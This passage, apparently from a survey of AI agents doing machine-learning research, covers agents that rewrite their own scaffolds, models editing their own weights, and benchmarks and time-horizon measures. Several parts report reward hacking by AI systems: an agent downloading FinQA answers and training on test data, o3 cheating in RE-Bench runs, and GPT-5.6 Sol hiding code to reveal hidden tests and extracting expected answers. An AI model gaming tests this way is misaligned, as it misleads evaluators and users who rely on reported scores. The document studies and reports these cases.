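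Li and Talwalkar objected that random search did nearly as well as the older architecture searches, and the same objection applies to searches that use language models. A comparable control would be to ask the model for the same number of designs without showing it any earlier scores, and then pick the best. If the full loop of selection and feedback did no better, it would have added nothing to what the model could already write. Researchers also need to check the designs against the published literature for novelty, because a design can be new to the people running the search and still be a recombination of papers in the training data.

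### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent can also use this loop to improve its own code. An older proposal, the Gödel machine, allowed a program to rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so newer systems test the changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects among them by performance on software tasks. The reasoning is that an agent that is better at programming should also be better at reprogramming itself.

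The rewrites change only the scaffold around the language model, not the model itself. In the AIDE² run that kept seven of 99 rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose them and Gemini 3 Flash inside every agent they graded.

The rewrites look like good engineering. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring script, so nearly all of its attempts descended from one draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as a conservative edit or an aggressive rewrite, and favours those that have worked while still trying the others. Every five steps, it also takes the best script so far and continues it under a different strategy. Its prompts include a summary of the run instead of the whole history, which made typical prompts about seven times shorter on one outside benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. With a fixed budget,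 shorter prompts can allow more attempts.

The loop added a rule to stop the agent from choosing a script that had scored high by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the outside benchmarks, it never changed a choice. They say they can't tell which parts of the final agent produce the gains. An earlier agent, from step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks.

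By the calculation above, luck alone would produce about four accepted rewrites in a run of this length, and two further runs accepted only two and four. The count of seven is therefore weak evidence of real improvement, and the case for it depends on the outside benchmarks.

Recursive self-improvement would also require a better agent to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having the self-improved agent from step 47 propose rewrites and comparing it with the engineers' own agent in the same job. Each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent. That would be an advantage if it held up, but three runs each are too few to tell,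 and more would have cost too much.

A scaffold can also become too specialised to the tasks used to select it. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, describes RRSI, a system that limits the size of each rewrite and removes changes that seem to exploit a particular test. RRSI scored up to 6.0 percentage points higher than the same process without these limits on the tasks used for selection, and up to 4.3 points higher on others. The survey also describes ELITE, which merges compatible ideas from several rewrites without scoring each one on the target tasks. ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% in the same comparison but took nearly nine times as long. These are large gains for a fixed model, although repairing software is only part of building a learned model.

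### Editing the weights directly

Training changes weights by following gradients. In November 2026, two groups reported that a language model could instead write code that edits particular weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes an earlier method, SEAL, in which the model writes its own training examples and settings, but ordinary gradient-based training still changes the weights.

The first of the two reports was a blog post by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 800 million weights. Qwen tended to repeat the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian report on the experiment, 93% of its answers on the mathematics test MATH-500 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, or word fragments. Astra traced the repetition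 to a pattern in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

That is a large gain from a tiny edit, but the edit mostly let the model finish answers it could already work out. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself, they got no significant improvement in mathematics. Its errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the group published complete logs of its experiments, so others can check each step.

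Astra also wrote the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch. These are not learned models in the strict sense, because no training procedure fitted their weights to data.

Two weeks later, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model could do this to itself. The group, led from the University of Illinois, gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights, to graded answers to mathematics practice problems, and to a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimisers. In each session a model could run code up to 200 times and test its edits by running itself up to 20 times. To compare the original and edited versions, the group tested both on the same problems with the same random seeds, which removes some of the noise.

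The largest model, with 27 billion weights, also lost many answers by failing to stop. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times. In one session it looked at its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It averaged them at layer 8 over 20 answers that finished and over 20 that ran out of tokens. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction u. The model then edited two weight matrices in that layer:

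W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

If a matrix produces an output y, uᵀy measures how far y points along u. The edit shrinks that part of the output by 5%, for example from 2.0 to 1.9, and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy on 490 problems that no session had used rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that just passed the group's test of statistical significance.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard that tested each edit once, before the model could submit it, on practice problems the model could not see. With this safeguard, the best session raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, or about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920, with eight answers per problem. The edit only added 0.5 to one constant in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of earlier text. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens. As with Astra's edit, the result is good evidence that the edit repaired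 a fault, but much weaker evidence that it improved mathematical ability.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of each model by filling eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. The table shows the results of both experiments and, for the largest model, adds the better of the two protocols.

| Size of model | Accuracy after editing its own weights | Accuracy of the damaged copy after repair |
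|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | no edit | no edit |
| 4 billion | withdrew its edits | 0.0% (41.0% before the damage) |
| 9 billion | 0.0%, down from 47.5% | 0.0% (47.5% before the damage) |
| 27 billion | 58.3%, or 63.8% with the added check, up from 57.2% | 33.0% (58.5% before the damage) |

The 27-billion-weight model found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in any other. The model then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others. Changing only the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes reduced accuracy. Still, the repair also helped on tasks other than the mathematics problems used to find it, raising accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%. Many real faults would be harder to repair, since this damage was in one place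 and produced values that stood out clearly.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The smaller models did add random noise to their weights, whereas the largest measured something first. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights and one on a damaged copy, and all the models came from one family. More sessions might show that a 9-billion-weight model sometimes succeeds, or that better tools would help it.

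The paper's description of accuracy that "only rises" over eight sessions could also mislead. Every session started from the original weights, so the last edit did not build on the earlier ones. Accuracy rose because the edits the model happened to submit later were better, and the experiment doesn't test whether an edited model can keep improving itself.

### How often it works, and at what cost

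One success is enough for a demonstration, but in those eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Withdrawing a bad edit is the right behaviour, though the session still costs money. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) adds that one of the three submitted edits gained only half a point, which was not statistically significant, and that the model had submitted nothing in two earlier sessions. By 26 November the newspaper had found no independent replication.

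Google has published less about failures. The closest figure to a success rate comes from mathematics, where Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. There is no such figure for training code, and the 2026 follow-up post lists successful projects but not the number that produced nothing useful.

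Reports of the resources used are just as incomplete. Astra's successful session on the small Qwen model took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, while Fan and colleagues say their most successful sessions ran for a few hours on one GPU. Neither figure includes the time researchers spent building the tools and choosing a model with a fault worth repairing. In one study of self-improving agents that 虎嗅网 summarises, checking the candidate changes accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the total cost, and simple baselines could save around two-thirds of the tokens.

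Cheaper language models would do little to reduce the total cost if most of it comes from checking the code they write, especially when each check requires a training run. To find out how often this process of writing and checking code recovers its cost, researchers would have to fix the tasks and the budget in advance and count every attempt, including failures.

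## Benchmarks scored against competitions and published results

A benchmark fixes the tasks, the data and the scoring rule before any agent starts, so the results include failures as well as successes. The benchmarks in this section also allow comparison with people, who have already worked on the same problems in public competitions or published papers.

Qian Huang and colleagues published an early benchmark, MLAgentBench, in 2023. In each of its 13 tasks, an agent tries to improve on a baseline result by editing code. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues note in *1GC-7RC* (2026) that MLAgentBench has no strict time limit and allows pretrained weights, so an agent can start from an already trained model. Their benchmark has seven tasks of 40 to 120 minutes each, and in six of them the agent must train its model from scratch.

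### Medals on MLE-bench

OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024. It contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions on a dataset. As *When Agents Train Algorithms* describes, each competition comes with a task description, training and test data, grading code, the leaderboard of human contestants and a complexity rating. Low complexity means an experienced person could write a solution in under two hours, not counting training time. The 22 low-complexity competitions form MLE-bench Lite, a version that is cheaper to run.

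An agent normally has 24 hours. It looks at the data, trains models and hands in predictions for test examples whose answers it can't see. The grading code scores the predictions and compares the score with the human leaderboard. The medal then depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
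| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of all teams |

In one of the competitions, Random Acts of Pizza, the task is to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit succeeded. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful request above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With 462 teams, the gold cut-off is 10 + 0.002 × 462 = 10.9, which rounds down to tenth place. The AUC needed for gold is 0.97908, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026). An agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) earned silver with an AUC of 0.79847, which puts it between 11th and 50th place. A far better model, with an AUC of 0.97, would also earn silver.

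Tiny differences in score can also decide a medal. In a competition to spot cacti in aerial photos, 150 teams scored a perfect 1, so gold requires the same score. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a score of 0.99996 earns no medal.

For this reason Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer to rank agents by percentile:

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place. Fiftieth place out of 462 gives a percentile of 89.4. The choice of measure can change which agent comes first. AIRA2, which the team built at Meta, had a mean percentile of 81.5 after 24 hours on a subset of 30 competitions, and a rival called CobraAgent had 72.7. But CobraAgent earned medals in 78.9% of its runs and AIRA2 in only 72.2%. AIRA2 earned gold far more often (41.1% against 16.7%), and a gold counts the same as a bronze in the medal rate.

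### Progress since the launch

The main score is usually the share of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best combination at launch scored 16.9%. It paired OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, an earlier agent from the makers of AIDE². By March 2026, the top entry in Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party listing, was Disarray, an agent that combines two Claude models with GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. Disarray scored 77.78% overall and 90.91% on the low-complexity competitions.

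Newer results are hard to compare with that figure because teams count medals differently. The official *MLE-bench* repository recommends averaging over at least three runs per competition. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72%, but it counts a competition if any of three runs earned a medal, so the average over the runs cannot be higher than 72%. *Praxist* (2026) reports only one run per competition and does not compare its results with the public leaderboard. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers used test grades between rounds to improve the system, so its medals are poor evidence of how it would do on a new competition. Still, the rise from 17% to 78% is too large for differences in counting to explain.

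### Tasks from research code and papers

An agent can win a Kaggle medal without changing the learning algorithm. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI4AI-Bench* that these competitions mainly reward feature engineering (preparing better inputs) and ensembling (combining the predictions of several models). Newer benchmarks therefore take their tasks from research.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, chose 18 tasks from public research code in ten areas, such as privacy, fairness and machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. The agent has 100 attempts to improve a standard method. Its score is the gain on a held-out test set as a share of the metric's full range:

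score = max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|)

Zou and colleagues compared six agents, all using GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so only their search strategies differed. Raising accuracy from 60% to 65% scores 0.05. The most elaborate agent, The AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of solutions in four stages and scored 0.193. Karpathy's autoresearch, which simply keeps each edit that helps, scored 0.192.

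FML-bench also has 12 measures of how an agent works, such as how far its code moves from the starting point and how soon it first beats the baseline. Runs that beat the baseline early tended to finish with higher scores, though the correlation was weak. The number of tokens used had no relation to the score.

Zou and colleagues then built AdaptiveSearch, which begins like autoresearch and explores several branches once progress stalls. It had the top score, 0.208. However, they designed it after studying the results on these 18 tasks and tested it on the same tasks, so its small lead may not carry over to others. The averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. Four of the 18 accounted for more than three-fifths of The AI Scientist v2's total.

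AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from recent papers, in areas such as language, time-series forecasting and the properties of molecules. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that the agent receives training data, test inputs and 24 hours on an H200 GPU, but no starting code. The overall score averages the results after converting them to a common scale. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave AIRA2 eight H200s for about 72 hours, about 24 times the computing time, and it beat the published result on 11 tasks.

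They then read the code behind the 11 wins and found only six legitimate. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the correct answers from the internet and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score. On another task, it had trained on the test set. Four of the legitimate wins were predictions of molecular properties, with errors 8% to 29% below the published ones. The agent achieved these results by combining known techniques, mostly ensembles of existing architectures, rather than inventing a new method.

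AI4AI-Bench tests whether an agent can improve the training algorithm itself. Chi and colleagues froze ten research repositories, each with a different kind of algorithm. The agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, and can check its ideas against a cheap approximate score. The benchmark then discards everything except the code, runs it from the beginning for up to 12 hours and measures the result with an evaluator that the agent never had access to. The repository's original code goes through the same procedure and becomes the baseline, worth 0.1. A model that carries no information scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. For results better than the baseline:

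score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(b))

where x is the agent's result, b the baseline, x* the perfect result and φ a function that puts the metric on a sensible scale. One task is to remove weights from a language model with as little damage as possible, and its metric is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Here φ is minus the logarithm. The best submissions cut perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, so:

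score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / ln 53.4 ≈ 0.42

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 0.250 across all ten tasks and five reasoning-effort settings. Across all systems, 124 of 290 attempts scored below the original code. The benchmark has no human attempts, and a near-perfect score may be impossible with such small models, so the low averages don't show that people would do better.

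Chi and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the training run went, such as its length or learning rate, and the other 122 changed how the model learns, such as its loss function. Submissions that changed how the model learns scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the gap doesn't prove that the changes caused the higher scores. In the most successful case, several agents replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of optimal moves and got a perfect score on a puzzle task. Without that task, Opus 5's average falls to about 0.205.

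*NatureBench* (2026) contains 90 tasks from papers that appeared in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. The agent gets the paper's data and a description of the problem but not the method, and has four hours without web search. Its score is the relative gap to the published result:

g = d × (m − m_pub) / |m_pub|

where m is the agent's result, m_pub the published one, and d is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better. A task counts as matched if g is at least 0 and as surpassed if g is above 0.1. In the benchmark's main experiment, the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, matched 47.8% of the published results and surpassed 17.8%. In a closer analysis of ten agents, the largest group of successes came from turning a scientific problem into ordinary prediction from labelled examples. The most common cause of failure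 was choosing the wrong method.

How hard it is to surpass a paper depends on the metric the paper reports. If the published accuracy is 0.95, an agent would need 1.045, which is impossible, but if the paper reports the same result as an error of 0.05, an error just below 0.045 is enough. The 17.8% may therefore understate what the agent achieved. However, agents can check their scores on the hidden test answers as often as they like during the four hours, so they can tune their models to those answers, which may inflate the match rate.

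### Model, scaffold and compute

Each of these benchmarks scores a language model together with its scaffold and the hardware and time it was given. New systems usually change several of these at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues separated the effects by changing one part of AIRA2 at a time and testing each version on the 30 competitions.

Like AlphaEvolve, AIRA2 keeps a population of solutions. Up to eight agents, each with its own GPU, improve or combine these solutions. In the table, every row after the first uses Gemini 3.0, and each of the last four rows differs from the second row in one respect.

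| Version of AIRA2 | Mean percentile, 24 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours | Mean percentile, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, eight GPUs | 81.5 | 72.2% | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0, eight GPUs | 71.8 | 57.8% | 76.0 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 41.1% | 63.5 |
| Independent attempts, no shared population | 64.0 | 45.9% | 65.2 |
| Single prompts in place of agents | 68.6 | 52.2% | 73.7 |
| Agents report their own validation scores | 56.8 | 46.5% | 56.3 |

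The newer model alone raised the 24-hour percentile by about 10 points. Using eight GPUs instead of one raised it by 15 points, but took eight times the compute. Eight GPUs reached 59.9 after three hours, which is only 3.1 points higher than one GPU reached with the same total GPU time over 24 hours. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The advantage of working in parallel grew at larger compute budgets.

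Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the Gemini 3.0 results, with N for the number of GPUs and t for the hours:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

For 24 hours, it gives about 57 for one GPU, 74 for eight and 77 for sixteen. The figure for sixteen is an extrapolation, since no test used more than eight, but the test data already show diminishing returns, with four GPUs doing almost as well as eight.

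Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared scaffolds using the same model, with one GPU and the same amount of time for each system. The largest effect came from letting the model edit files and run code itself. In the older arrangement, the model writes a whole script in a chat, and an outer program runs it and sends back any errors. Once the model could run code, the choice between four search strategies changed results by at most 2.7 percentile points, which is within the noise.

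The simplest agent, Malena, drops the outer search. It runs as one long session with a few basic tools and a short prompt to continue whenever the model stops. With the open model GLM 5.2, it earned medals on 62.5% of competitions in a set of 30, compared with 47.1% for the best of the published scaffolds tested. On 40 NatureBench tasks with another open model, Kimi K3, Malena and a multi-agent system called AiScientist scored about the same. A more elaborate scaffold, MLEvolve, did better on average only with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the difference in medal rate was within the noise.

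Brilliantov and colleagues may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals, although they fixed bugs in the rival systems and tried different settings for them. They claim only that the elaborate scaffolds do no better with strong models, and their data support this well.

This seems to conflict with AIRA2, where sharing solutions between agents added 7.8 points. But AIRA2 used eight GPUs and Malena used one. A strong model may need little help to use a single GPU well, while extra hardware is wasted if eight agents don't share what they find. Neither study varied model, scaffold and compute together, so their exact contributions can't be separated. Better models have probably contributed more to medal rates since 2024 than better search has, and large amounts of compute can add about as much as a new model version.

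### Choosing which model to submit

An agent that has trained dozens of models must submit one without seeing the test scores. It usually picks the one with the best validation score, though that score may be partly luck. Earlier work that Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite found that choosing by test score instead would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

AIRA2 takes the scoring away from the agents. It trains on 80% of the labelled data, scores candidates on another 10% during the search and makes the final choice on the remaining 10%. These splits never change, and the agents can't see the labels in the last two parts. When agents chose their own splits and reported their own scores, the percentile after 24 hours was 15 points lower, and two more days of search brought no improvement. Some of their evaluation code had bugs that gave useless models perfect validation scores.

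Researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on the search overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that choosing solutions using the same data as the search worked almost as well as using untouched data, so noisy and inconsistent scoring is the more likely cause. Results from Malena support this explanation. Malena kept the same validation code for a whole session, and its choices fell only 1.9 percentile points short of the best it had produced, compared with 6.8 points for separate attempts that each wrote their own code.

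Using more agents can make it harder to choose which model to submit. On 14 competitions, three parallel Malena sessions that could send each other messages produced a medal-winning model in 53.0% of runs but submitted one in only 33.3%. A single session submitted one in 55.7%. Scores that take the best test result overstate the value of such a system, because a company that uses it gets the model the system picks.

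### Public solutions and small tasks

Many top Kaggle solutions are public and may be in a language model's training data. OpenAI used a plagiarism detector to compare the agents' submissions with top solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, and also ran experiments on contamination. A plagiarism detector can find copied code, but it may miss an idea from the training data that the model implements in new code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that a longer search may just give the model more chances to reproduce a winning solution from its training data.

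Knowing the method isn't always enough to match a published result, though. When the NatureBench team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source papers and told it to reproduce them, it came within 5% of the published result on only 30 of the 90 tasks. The four-hour limit was part of the reason, so some failures on that benchmark reflect too little time rather than a lack of ideas.

Agents also have newer tools than the people they compete against. In a competition to detect insults in online comments, a gold medal requires an AUC of 0.833, and the agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* reached 0.953. On an image competition from 2020, AIRA2 used a pretrained network released in 2023. A medal therefore shows that an agent with current tools can beat people who worked with older ones. Kaggle teams have more time, however, often weeks or months compared with an agent's one day. RE-Bench avoids both problems by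 giving people and agents the same task under similar conditions.

OpenAI acknowledges that MLE-bench covers only problems with a clear question, a clean dataset and a simple metric. The research benchmarks are more varied, but their tasks are still small. For example, a validation run in FML-bench must finish within 40 minutes on one GPU. PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train a language model, is closer to the work of an AI company, but even there people choose the problem and the metric before the agent starts.

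## Tests timed against human researchers

Researchers can compare people and agents directly by giving both the same files, instructions and hardware, and recording how far each gets and how long it takes. METR has done the best-known work of this kind.

### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, describe its seven environments, each a small research-engineering problem with a working but poor starting solution. The participant has to do one of the following:

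- make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behaviour
- write a fast GPU kernel for a running-total calculation
- repair a language model whose embedding (the table that turns words into numbers) is scrambled
- predict from small experiments which model size and training length would work best with far more compute
- build a language model without using division or exponentials
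- train GPT-2, an old and weak model, to answer questions
- write a scaffold with which GPT-3.5 can solve programming-contest problems

These tasks have different metrics, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale:

s = (x − x_start) / (x_ref − x_start)

where x is the participant's result, x_start the result of the starting solution and x_ref that of a strong reference solution written by an expert. If the starting model has a loss of 5 and the reference solution a loss of 2, a participant who reaches 3 scores 0.67. Anyone who beats the reference scores above 1.

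The human participants were 61 experts recruited through professional networks, a hiring process and graduate programmes in machine learning. They made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of these attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview, in scaffolds that included AIDE.

With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Much of the agents' early lead came from speed, since they wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. They also knew many standard tricks, while a person could spend much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any human participant did.

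The agents gained little from extra time. They often failed to learn from a surprising result or kept working from a wrong assumption, so Wijk and colleagues got better scores by splitting a long budget into many short runs and keeping the best one. Repeating half-hour runs only helps an agent find ideas it can develop within half an hour. The 32-hour human figure also combines separate eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show how well one expert would do with that much time.

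These results are now out of date. By February 2026, METR estimated that the best model could succeed at half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, which is longer than any RE-Bench attempt. But reward hacking makes later RE-Bench scores harder to interpret. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another set of tasks. RE-Bench usually lets the agent see the scoring code, which helps people and agents check their progress but also helps agents find flaws to exploit.

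### Turning task lengths into a time horizon

RE-Bench can compare two systems only if its tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for them. In March 2025, METR combined it with easier tasks to cover a much wider range of ability, and measured the difficulty of every task by how long skilled people took to complete it. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set of easier tasks has 66 single steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while RE-Bench contains problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

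A model then attempts all the tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

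Suppose the fit gives h = 4 hours and β = 0.7. Each doubling of task length then roughly halves the odds of success. The model has a 67% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task, 33% on an eight-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

h₈₀ = h × 2^(−ln 4 / β) ≈ 4 × 2^(−1.98) ≈ 1 hour

A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour would fail half of its four-hour tasks but only one in five of its one-hour tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to hand over without review. The gap is similar for real models. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, while the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours.

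The hours in a time horizon are the hours a task takes humans, so an agent may finish a 12-hour task much sooner. The people METR timed were usually new to the code they worked on. According to Naam, an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth of their time.

### The estimates so far

METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table combines these results with later ones.

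| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
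| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating | too uncertain to use |

The figure for Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours in January. METR later corrected a modelling error, and in October Metavert found a figure of 4.9 hours in METR's data file. The list has gaps because METR sometimes lacks the capacity to measure a new release, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

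The growth from minutes to hours is far larger than the uncertainty in any of the early estimates, but the last few rows are much less certain. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to locate the 50% point, and the best models now pass nearly everything. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Most of the human times for long tasks are also estimates, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

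In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. The interval, from 5 to 66 hours, was too wide to tell whether progress had really jumped. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged task set is nearly saturated.

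### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's January 2026 release gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts:

| Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting point, so a single exponential curve doesn't fit the whole period well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds faster progress on several measures since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models produce many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

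The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the old set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. Although the models were the same, the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, but considers them an improvement overall.

A task that takes humans ten times as long isn't always much harder for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from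 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and part of that steep rise may reflect how little difficulty increases over this range.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. METR averages only successful human attempts, and taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they double. The doubling time would change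 if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, code that the model hid in an intermediate submission revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

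The time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs. The Decoder reports a range from 11.3 hours, if every detected cheat counts as a failure, to over 270 hours, if every one counts as a success. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that is over a year and a half of progress.

So few long tasks can produce such a large gap because they determine where the curve falls to 50%. If the model fails several of them, the curve reaches 50% within the range of task lengths that METR tested. Counting those runs as successes leaves hardly any failures, so the 50% point is extrapolated beyond that range, to tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

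Counting cheating as a failure may understate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR regards none of the resulting figures as a reliable measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It also notes that prompts and the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. It still judged from the wider evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

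### Test tasks and everyday research

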